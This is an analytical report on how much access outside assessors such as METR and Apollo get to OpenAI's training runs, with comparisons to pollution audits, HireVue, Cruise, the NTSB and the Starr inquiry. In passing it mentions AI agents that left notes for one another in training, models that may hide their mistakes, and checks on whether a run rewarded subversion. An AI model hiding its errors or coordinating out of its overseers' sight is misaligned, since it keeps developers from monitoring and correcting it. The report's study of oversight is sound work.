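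For the first phase, OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misaligned behaviour only in its largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to a footnote in the announcement, this scope is "less expansive" than METR's alignment proposal, "which envisions a broad survey of misalignment". OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader look at OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

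Within that run, METR's terms are fairly good. It sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It can also design experiments to draw out behaviour that OpenAI's tools may have missed. METR and Redwood had none of that freedom in August, when OpenAI had locked away the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Examining a training run also makes sense because the agents' habit of leaving notes for one another first appeared in training in May.

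But a single run can't show whether a problem is common. If METR finds that models in this run hide their mistakes, it won't know whether GPT-6 Astra does the same. METR also can't work through OpenAI's list of past incidents, which was the starting point of its own proposal. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the details of METR's work "extremely narrow", although he thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step.

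### Staff, Slack and three dismissals

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She probably meant Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's descriptions of their work mention researchers who can provide context. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

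She also complained that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. Model transcripts record what an agent did, but Slack messages would show who noticed, how worried they were and who told them to carry on. Those messages are probably the best evidence about the 27 June alert. OpenAI has a fair reason not to hand over its whole Slack, which also contains salaries, legal advice and gossip, but it could open the channels where staff discuss alerts and safety tests.

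Mother Jones added that, in many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It also objected that assessors get different terms and different amounts of time. Different terms make sense for different tasks, but letting a company approve individual assessors is harder to defend, since an airline cannot veto the investigators who examine its crashes.

The sharpest criticism came from Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the end of September. According to Mediafax, OpenAI accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. They replied that they had acted within their duties. OpenAI says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

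Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

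All three are in dispute with OpenAI, so their account calls for some caution. But they know how the company deals with outside assessors, and the published terms support their main point. The dismissals also affect the programme directly, whoever is in the right, because employees who watched three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably be careful with the next outsider, even with OpenAI's permission to talk.

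OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and pointed to the process for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

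There is no industry standard for outside assessors' access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that evaluators had no common framework even for describing it. But Altman's promise can be measured against what OpenAI's own researchers can open on their laptops, which OpenAI knows without an industry standard. The promise of deeper access has some substance, because OpenAI has already outlined further work with METR and Transluce. Being able to ask for more staff helps only if OpenAI is willing to agree.

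### Apollo objects

In early December, within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI wasn't giving the assessors the promised access. He said OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the evaluation as one part of one model's training, reinforcement learning. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) relays this account from TechCrunch's reporting.

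Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the talks were still open. He said the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. METR appears to be examining the same run.

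Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit lies. Chen may be describing where the access starts, and Meinke where he thinks it will end. OpenAI didn't say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

The scope of access makes a large difference to Apollo's four claims. With one reinforcement learning run, Apollo could say something about whether that run rewarded subversion, and it could probably test how readable the model's reasoning was. The run's transcripts contain nothing about how employees later used the model or any other model, so Apollo couldn't assess internal use. If Meinke is right about the whole scope, much of the second report will have to list questions Apollo couldn't assess. If Chen is right, Apollo should receive the missing records before its four months are over.

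Experts who spoke to TechCrunch thought the restriction would stop Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's models follow their developers' aims. Nightingale went further in a memo, predicting that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would be a legitimate result, though a disappointing one for six people and four months of work. Apollo's terms clearly allow it, and financial auditors issue a similar disclaimer when a client's records are missing.

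Encouragingly, Meinke could say publicly, while the work was under way, that his access was inadequate. METR's staff could not have done so as freely under June's approval terms. The other three assessors either declined to comment to TechCrunch or didn't respond. Transluce had said at the start that its access wasn't comparable to an employee's.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has described wider access than OpenAI has. Its embedded evaluators would be able to watch training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that, by Anthropic's account, six people from METR are getting "employee-like" access, which covers the company's offices and its research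 staff.

Those arrangements are separate from the 11-week assessment that METR published on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made this distinction in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, and had complete independence in its conclusions. He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the assessment illustrated well why embedded evaluators are a good idea.

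Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding, so its general description doesn't yet show what an evaluator could publish over the company's objection. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are narrower but much more specific. Anthropic also still grants access voluntarily, and Mother Jones judged that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners.

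A different problem is that Anthropic has commercial ties to its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. EU law already applies a similar principle to the auditors of large online platforms. Faculty may do an excellent job, and a large consultancy can supply far more people than a small non-profit. But a critical report on Anthropic's training could damage a business that Accenture runs jointly with Anthropic, and readers of a favourable report would have to take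 that into account.

Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR already takes no payment for its assessments. A non-profit that pays its own staff can leave over bad terms without losing a fee, but it would lose its access to the company, which is METR's reason for doing the assessments.

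## Does scope affect whether findings are believed and used?

Scope can make a finding less credible in two ways. If the company being examined chooses the questions, readers may suspect it of avoiding the awkward ones. If readers mistake a narrow finding for a general clearance, they may stop trusting the examiner when something outside the scope goes wrong. Whatever the scope, a finding can also lose credibility if the examiner needs the company's goodwill for its next job, because it then has a reason to be lenient.

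These problems need different remedies. Someone other than the company could write the questions, and a clearer statement of scope might prevent some of the misreading. Neither change would address an examiner's fear of losing a client, which is the problem with the strongest evidence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, but proper measurements cost about 20,000 to 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up the readings.

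Four economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two regions that had to use private audit firms. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the existing system. For the other half, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
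2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. They sent outside experts to measure the pollution again after a random fifth of the auditors' visits, without warning the plants.
4. In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Such false reports were 80% less common under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

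Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment shows that how auditors are selected and paid, and whether anyone checks their work, can change what they report. It doesn't test scope, because the regulation fixed the format of the report and auditors in both groups had the same questions to answer. The researchers also introduced their four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

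The old system already had safeguards like those in AI audit laws. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and they could lose it for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, compared with ten years under the EU's Digital Services Act. Many auditors still filed false readings, because a plant that disliked an honest report could hire another auditor.

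The comparison with AI has limits. The audit firms in Gujarat were small and sold a cheap, standard product. Universities and similar institutions audited the most polluting plants, and the researchers thought these auditors might care more about their reputations, though they had no data on this group. METR is arguably more like a university than a cut-price audit firm. It doesn't charge companies a fee, so they can't threaten to withhold one, but they can still decline to invite it back.

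The random rechecks could work in AI if companies kept their records. A second auditor could reread a random fifth of the transcripts the first had examined, without the first knowing which. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could do this. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' shorter report for one of the study's funders, puts the cost of the Gujarat rechecks at about $180 per plant per year. Rechecking an AI company's audit would cost far more, but probably still much less than the audit itself.

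The shorter report also has early results from a second experiment, on about 960 plants, in which the regulator inspected half of them more often. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year, and citations for violations more than doubled. But serious penalties hardly increased, and pollution didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. The extra inspections did little when violators faced few consequences. This is probably the closest the Gujarat research comes to a lesson about scope, since a wider AI audit would also uncover more violations without making anyone act on them.

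### HireVue advertises an audit

HireVue sells software for interviewing and assessing job applicants. After critics accused its algorithms of bias, it brought in O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about harmful algorithms. The audit covered only HireVue's ready-made tests for early-career and campus hires. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states this limit in its title and opening sentence, and lists steps HireVue was taking in response to the findings.

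In a January 2021 press release, HireVue (2021) described itself as an industry leader in the "transparent and ethical use of AI in hiring" and quoted the conclusion of ORCAA's audit that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The release disclosed that ORCAA had examined a test for early-career candidates, but called this a "representative use case", which implies that the result also applies to tests ORCAA hadn't examined.

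The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) reports that critics widely accused HireVue of using the audit as a publicity stunt, because it hadn't covered the company's whole evaluation process. The criticism is fair to HireVue but a little unfair to the auditors. HireVue's Lindsey Zuloaga told Fortune she was struck by how far they went to find the different kinds of people the algorithms affected. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) also reports that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used the predictive feature. At the rest, people reviewed the candidates' videos, and an audit of the algorithms can't show whether those reviewers were fair.

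Critics use the term "audit washing" for cases like this, where a company uses a narrow or not very independent audit to claim more assurance than the auditor gave. It can happen without anyone making a false statement. ORCAA described its scope correctly and HireVue quoted ORCAA correctly, but a hurried reader could still conclude that somebody had checked HireVue's software for bias.

Stating the scope in the report is necessary but doesn't prevent audit washing, because the company writes the press release and can leave the scope out. California's AB 1405 will require registered auditors to state their scope and its gaps, but only in the report. Auditors could go further by requiring in their contracts that clients include the sentence on scope whenever they quote a conclusion. A client's refusal would suggest that it plans to quote conclusions without the scope.

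Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reviews the early public audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them, and argues that auditing will not produce accountability on its own. It calls for specific standards for what counts as an audit and a regulator to enforce them. Standards would make it harder for a company to present a check of one test as an audit of its whole business.

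### Cruise pays for a harsh report

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. The taxi hit her too. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise stopped its whole fleet.

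GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). The investigation covered only one crash and what Cruise told regulators and the media about it afterwards. Even so, the lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 internal documents, according to Rogerson's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024).

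The investigators Cruise hired blamed poor leadership, an "us-versus-them" mentality and an adversarial approach to regulators. Cruise accepted the conclusions and published the report on 25 January 2024. This is some evidence that a company can set the subject, pay the investigator and still receive a report that damages it. The narrow scope may have helped, because it is harder to give vague answers when there are only a few questions and 200,000 documents to draw on.

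But Cruise also had reasons to want a harsh report. By the time it came out, the co-founders and nine other leaders had gone, so much of the blame fell on people who no longer worked there. GM hoped that admitting fault would help get the cars back on the road (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). Federal prosecutors were also investigating, and the report was more favourable to Cruise on the question that probably mattered most to them. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or staff had intended to mislead regulators, according to CBT News. Criticism of the client is therefore weaker evidence of a report's credibility when the client had little to lose from it.

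Cruise was not entirely free to decide whether to publish the Quinn Emanuel report. It had offered to settle a case with California's utilities regulator, and on 12 January a judge at the regulator ordered it to attach the report to its request for approval, due by 30 January. Cruise (2024) told the regulator that the report was complete and public a few days before that deadline. Cruise might have published it anyway, but the order meant it could not delay while it considered whether publication would be worth the reaction.

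### OpenAI publishes a summary

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later. In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, read more than 30,000 documents, and could add issues it came across. By OpenAI's description, WilmerHale had a fairly broad scope and good access.

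OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024 but not the full report, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had lost trust in Altman, and that its decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

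"Did not mandate removal" is a weak finding. Very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, and a board may reasonably dismiss one for much less. The phrase would fit whether Altman had done nothing wrong or had behaved badly but left the directors a choice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports in its first sentence that Altman was cleared of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired", but its headline omits that condition.

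In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, alleged that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, after she co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2024). WilmerHale interviewed members of the old board and may well have examined this allegation, but the summary doesn't address it. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons for the dismissal, but this doesn't settle whether those reasons were justified.

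A wider scope would not have helped the public here, because people outside OpenAI can't read most of what WilmerHale found within the scope it had. The committee also had an interest in the outcome, since the company had already rehired Altman and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis. The committee may have reported the findings accurately, but readers can't check. Anyone who doubted Quinn Emanuel's reading of the Cruise documents could at least follow its reasoning.

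### Nobody has isolated scope from independence

The company or its board chose the examiner in all three cases, so who did the hiring can't explain why people received the results so differently. The Cruise report, which was narrow but became public and was unflattering, seems to have been taken more seriously than the HireVue audit, which was narrow and flattering, or the WilmerHale review, which was broad but mostly private. This suggests that publication, and whether the findings hurt the client, matter more than scope. Three well-known cases that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for anything more precise.

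The Gujarat experiment varied auditors' independence but kept the scope of their audits the same, so it can't show how scope affects whether findings are believed and used. New York City's hiring audits can't show this either, because so few employers have posted one.

A fairly cheap experiment on readers could separate the effect of who sets an audit's scope from the effect of how broad the scope is. Researchers would show people an audit of an AI company, randomly varying whether the company or a regulator chose the questions and whether the audit covered one model or the whole company. They would then ask how much people trusted the findings and what they thought the auditor had checked. If trust depended mainly on who chose the questions, widening the scope would do little for credibility while the company kept control of it. If many readers of the one-model version thought the auditor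 had checked the whole company, that would be direct evidence of the misreading that HireVue's critics complained about. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI audits, so much of the current argument over scope, including the one about OpenAI's assessors, relies on reasonable guesses about what the public will believe.

### How often recipients adopt recommendations

People can believe a finding and still not act on it, so use has to be measured separately from belief. The NTSB tracks its recommendations until it closes them. It can't force anyone to comply, so the share that recipients adopt is a rough measure of its investigations' influence.

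The acceptance rate for NTSB safety recommendations is high. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts it between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), the agency closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, or about 90% acceptable.

The 2025 figure looks better than it is because a recommendation that the recipient rejects can stay open for years without being counted. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Coast Guard and the agencies of the Department of Transportation were still open with responses the NTSB considered unacceptable, including 62 to the highway safety agency and 60 to the FAA. During the year, the NTSB closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable. According to the NTSB's *Status definitions*, the agency also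 grades the responses itself and accepts an alternative measure if it meets the recommendation's aim.

Adoption is also slow. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) covers the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. Those closed by January 2025 took a median of 1,463 days to close, or about four years. Of the closed recommendations that recipients had either carried out or refused, 73% had an acceptable outcome, somewhat below the older overall rate.

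### Do specific recommendations do better than broad ones?

Recipients might adopt a small, specific change more readily than a change to how they manage safety. Roggow sorted the recommendations by what they would change, and combining his open and closed cases gives a rough test of this. The table leaves out nine recommendations that the NTSB withdrew after reconsidering them or that no longer applied.

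| What the recommendation would change | Number | Share with an unacceptable response or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The design of equipment that people use | 35 | 20% |
| Procedures | 48 | 21% |
| Weather information, airport layout and other physical surroundings | 60 | 23% |
| Company, management, staffing or regulatory matters | 100 | 29% |
| Training | 35 | 37% |
| All recommendations | 178 | 24% |

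Most recommendations fall into more than one category, so the rows overlap. Recommendations about companies, management or regulation had a higher unacceptable rate than the rest, 29% against 18%. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is suggestive at best. Roggow sorted the recommendations alone and ran no statistical tests.

Recommendations to train staff don't fit the expectation. They are about as specific as recommendations get, but they had the worst record in the table. The recipient may matter more than the breadth of the request. Seven in ten of the 187 recommendations went to the FAA, while those about equipment often went to manufacturers. In one instance, the NTSB asked the FAA and three private air traffic control companies to use recent midair collisions as examples in training controllers. The three companies did so to the NTSB's satisfaction,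 but the FAA did not. Scope can't explain the difference, since the request was identical.

Specific requests can move faster when the recipient agrees. The NTSB asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people couldn't release quickly, and the FAA issued the ban three days later. By contrast, the NTSB spent years recommending that charter airlines and similar operators have safety management systems, which are formal ways of finding and controlling their own risks. It repeated the request seven times before a 2024 rule allowed it to close the recommendation. An adoption rate counts the two recommendations equally, even though the harness ban removed one hazard and the 2024 rule should affect how every such operator deals with hazards that nobody has identified yet.

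The 2025 collision near Washington led to both narrow and broad recommendations. In March 2025, less than two months after the crash, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the design of the airspace around the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report in early 2026 contained 50 more, addressed to several organisations. Six months later, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) was still insisting that recipients had to implement all of them. The two sets differed in urgency, publicity and number of recipients as well as breadth, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

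Some of the most useful results never become recommendations. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 356 "safety actions", which include changes that organisations made while its investigators were still working. After two houses exploded in Jackson, Mississippi, in January 2024, the investigation started with one leaking coupling, but the gas company Atmos searched the whole city, found 2,206 underground leaks, and reported that it had repaired them all.

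The Chemical Safety Board got a similar result after the Texas City explosion, when BP followed its advice and set up a panel on safety at all of its US refineries. The request was broad, but BP had just lost a great deal of public trust, and that may be the best time to make such a request.

AI has no comparable record yet. Members of Congress used the METR and Redwood report mainly to ask about what it had left out, and a count of adopted recommendations would miss that kind of use. The first usable figures may come from the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to respond to their auditors' recommendations. Once several platforms have published their responses, researchers could sort them as Roggow did and also record what each auditor was allowed to examine.

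## What speaks for keeping investigators to a narrow remit?

Nobody has shown that people find a wide inquiry more credible than a narrow one, and a wide inquiry costs more and is more intrusive. Several arguments for a narrow remit don't depend on credibility. They concern the power to compel evidence, witnesses' willingness to talk, the time an inquiry takes, comparisons between companies, and the protection of secrets. Much of the evidence comes from outside AI. The best-known case is the Whitewater investigation in the United States, which began with an Arkansas savings bank and ended with President Clinton's sworn statements about his relationship with an intern.

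### Powers granted for a purpose

An investigator with a subpoena can make people hand over private letters and answer questions under threat of punishment. Lawmakers accept that intrusion for a stated reason. If the investigator uses these powers on another matter, nobody has decided that the new matter justifies the intrusion.

Congress tried to give the independent counsel a narrow remit when it created the office in 1978, after President Nixon had ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The Attorney General, a presidential appointee, could hardly investigate the president's circle without a conflict of interest, so the law required the Attorney General to ask three federal judges to appoint an outsider. The judges also defined the subject of the investigation. The outsider had a prosecutor's full powers, but only over that subject and related matters.

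In August 1994 the judges appointed Kenneth Starr, a former judge. The order, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1994), covered federal crimes relating "in any way" to the dealings of Bill Clinton, Hillary Clinton and their associate James McDougal with the savings bank, a company called Whitewater and a third firm. Over the next three and a half years his remit grew four times, to cover the firing of White House travel staff, FBI files held at the White House, a former White House lawyer's testimony to Congress, and finally the former intern Monica Lewinsky.

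The last extension of Starr's remit took four days. On 12 January 1998 his office heard that Lewinsky was planning to lie under oath in Paula Jones's sexual harassment suit against Clinton, and that she was pressing another witness to lie too. The Office of the Independent Counsel's *Starr Report* calls the link to Whitewater "complex but direct". Vernon Jordan, a friend of the president, was helping Lewinsky find a job, and he had earlier helped a central Whitewater figure find well-paid consulting work while that man was a potential witness. Starr's office told the Justice Department on 15 January, Attorney General Janet Reno asked the judges to extend the remit, and they did so on 16 January.

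Clinton gave his deposition in the Jones case the next day. Much of Starr's case for impeachment rested on that testimony, which did not exist when the judges signed the extension, let alone when they appointed him to look into Whitewater.

People who favour a narrow remit see the expansion of Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton as a clear case of mandate drift. The Los Angeles Times' *Starr Examines Clinton Link to Female Intern* noted at the time that the change brought the power of a criminal investigation to allegations about the president's sexual behaviour. In *Statement of Janet Reno*, Reno (1999) gave senators a general explanation for such drift, without commenting on any particular counsel. Ordinary prosecutors have many cases and limited money, so they have to choose what matters most. An independent counsel typically has one person to investigate, no practical limit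 on time or budget, and one chance to justify the expense. Reno thought it natural for someone in that position to follow every avenue and to want a prosecution at the end.

The difficulty with this lesson is that Starr had permission for the extensions, and Reno had asked for it. Starr (1999), in *Statement of Kenneth Starr*, told the same committee that Reno had found a conflict of interest in each of the four matters. Without the extensions, she would have had to seek a new independent counsel for each matter, and each would have started from nothing. Starr's office had not sought some of the extensions, but he conceded that their number may have contributed to the belief that he was investigating people rather than crimes.

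The judges could also refuse to widen a remit. In May 1998 Donald Smaltz, who was investigating gifts to Mike Espy, a former agriculture secretary, asked them to let him pursue other alleged crimes by Espy and people close to him. He pointed out that the new allegations involved the same suspect, the same concern about misconduct in high office and potentially eight of the same witnesses. The judges refused two weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *In re Espy* (1998). Because Reno opposed the request, they could interpret the original remit but not expand it, and the new allegations had nothing to do with gifts or with the misuse of Espy's office.

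In the Espy case, the limits on the investigator's remit were enforced and they held. In the Lewinsky case, the main person enforcing them was the Attorney General, who had good reasons for not wanting to handle the matter herself.

Congress let the law expire on 30 June 1999, as both Reno and Starr had advised. It had lapsed before, in 1992, after criticism of the breadth, length and expense of an inquiry into the Reagan administration's Iran-Contra affair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002). Congress revived it in 1994 largely because of Whitewater. This is fairly good evidence that when inquiries spread, later investigators can lose their powers. It is weaker evidence that a tighter remit would have saved the law, because Reno and Starr mostly blamed its structure. The Attorney General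 still made most of the important decisions, so the public never believed that politics had left the process. In testimony published by the U.S. Senate, the law professor Samuel Dash still defended the law and complained of the "publicly distorted image" of Starr's investigations.

Reno's account of the incentives is probably the most useful part for AI. Someone appointed to investigate one company over one disaster will feel the pressure she described, while a permanent body like the NTSB, with 2,000 accidents a year, has to finish each case and move on to the next. The argument about compulsion has little force against METR, which can look only where a company lets it, but it would matter a great deal for an AI accident board with subpoena power.

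### What people will tell an investigator

Witnesses are likely to say more when nobody can use their answers against them. An engineer who missed an alert has good reason to keep quiet if the investigator's notes could be used in a lawsuit, yet her explanation may be what investigators most need to know.

Under section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code's transport title, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report, as evidence or otherwise, in a suit for damages over something the report mentions. If a widow sues an airline, for example, her lawyers can't show the jury the page on which the board blamed poor maintenance. They have to prove the poor maintenance with their own witnesses. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, a federal court threw out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion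 That Relied On It*.

The bar on using NTSB reports in court is narrow. The NTSB's rules, in the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, apply it to the report that contains the board's own determinations, including the probable cause, and define a factual report separately. The losing side in *Olympic Air* argued that the factual information remained admissible. The bar also covers suits for damages, and doesn't stop a prosecutor or a regulator who wants to revoke a pilot's licence. Mostly it keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits, which gives companies less reason to fight the board over the report's wording.

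England goes further for health care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients and may not assess blame or liability in its final reports. Section 122 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* forbids it to disclose "protected material", meaning anything it holds for its investigations that relates to a safety incident and isn't already lawfully public. People call this the safe space. The MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, published by an organisation that defends doctors, describes a bargain in which HSSIB can compel health staff to cooperate but can't pass on what they submit.

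HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists exceptions that allow disclosure for investigations, for prosecuting offences, by order of the High Court, and where HSSIB reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing safety risk. HSSIB may also include protected material in a final report if the benefit to patients outweighs the harm, including the harm of deterring future witnesses.

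A wider purpose would undo both arrangements. If Congress asked the NTSB to decide who should compensate the victims as well as what caused the crash, keeping its reports out of damages suits would make no sense, and the manufacturers that now lend it engineers would want lawyers in every working group. In England the effect on individuals would be harsher. If HSSIB could compel a nurse to answer questions and then help her employer discipline her, she would have to choose between incriminating herself and breaking the law.

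### Almost moving HSSIB into the regulator

The British government's Health Bill, published in May 2026, would have abolished the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) as a separate body and given its staff and functions to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and care providers in England. One aim was to make it clear who was responsible for what across the health system, according to the bill's equality impact assessment, *Health Bill*.

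The CQC itself objected. In written evidence to a committee of MPs, quoted in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, it warned of a conflict of interest in "protecting the safe space between proposed investigatory and regulatory arms". An MP said in a Commons debate, reprinted in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, that because the CQC has a legal duty to act on the information it receives, staff might fear that what they told the investigators would no longer have the same protection. HSSIB (2026) wanted the investigators kept separate from the regulators if the move went ahead. The government replied that the bill explicitly preserved the safe space, according to Healthcare Management's *Health Bill risks 'patient safety bonfire', Lib Dems claim*.

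The government dropped the proposed transfer of HSSIB's functions in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet now refers to preserving HSSIB's current status.

The regulator was among those who thought the two jobs would clash, which is telling because it stood to gain staff and powers. But these were all predictions. HSSIB's chief executive, Dr Benneyworth, told MPs there was "no doubt" that the safe space improves safety, and cited a century of air accident investigation (TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*). That experience comes from another industry and doesn't measure how much more NHS staff disclose in a safe space.

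The best reply to the candour argument comes from people the safe space shuts out. Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, by a solicitor who acts for patients, calls the safe space a "cloak of secrecy". The solicitor's client had asked for documents about her own case just before the 2022 Act, when she had an arguable right to them, and the Act took that right away. *Health and Care Bill* (2022), from PHSO, the ombudsman for NHS complaints, objected that the Act would restrict the ombudsman's access to relevant evidence for the first time in its 55 years, because it would have to ask the High Court. The government's bill originally gave coroners access too, but the government removed it after a campaign that NHS Providers' *Sections 109-135; Schedules 13, 14 and 15* describes.

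These objections matter because a bereaved family wants to know who did what. But they are objections to secrecy, and a second inquiry with its own evidence can partly answer them. The family can still sue, complain or ask a coroner. If one investigator does everything, the family has no separate process to fall back on, and people may tell that investigator less.

AI investigators have no safe space. In one respect they need it less than HSSIB does, because their main evidence is often a transcript, which records what an agent did whether or not employees feel safe to speak. But investigators can learn why OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June, or who else heard about the alert, only from staff and their messages. Staff who saw three colleagues dismissed in a dispute over contact with outsiders have reason to be careful. The candour argument for a narrow purpose is therefore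 strongest when investigators ask broad questions.

### Quick answers from people who know the subject

A short list of questions lets investigators finish while the answer still matters. In the Jones case, Judge Susan Webber Wright barred both sides on 29 January 1998 from seeking more evidence about Lewinsky, although Jones's lawyers wanted it. She accepted that it might be relevant but held that it was not "essential to the core issues" and that pursuing it would cause too much delay. She was also concerned that it could damage Starr's criminal inquiry. She decided the case on 1 April. Starr still had investigations open a year later.

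Wright acknowledged that the evidence she excluded might have helped Jones show intent or habit. Jones lost and appealed. A narrow inquiry is quick partly because it leaves out evidence that could change the result.

A narrow remit guards against the over-investigation that publicity can encourage. When the Department of Justice under Janet Reno replaced the independent counsel law with its own rules, it kept the prosecutor's closing report confidential. The department's *Office of Special Counsel* (1999) explains that public reports had given counsels an incentive to over-investigate, to avoid criticism for leaving something unexamined. An AI investigator whose report will be public has the same incentive, but keeping the report private would defeat much of its purpose, so a written limit on the questions is the better protection.

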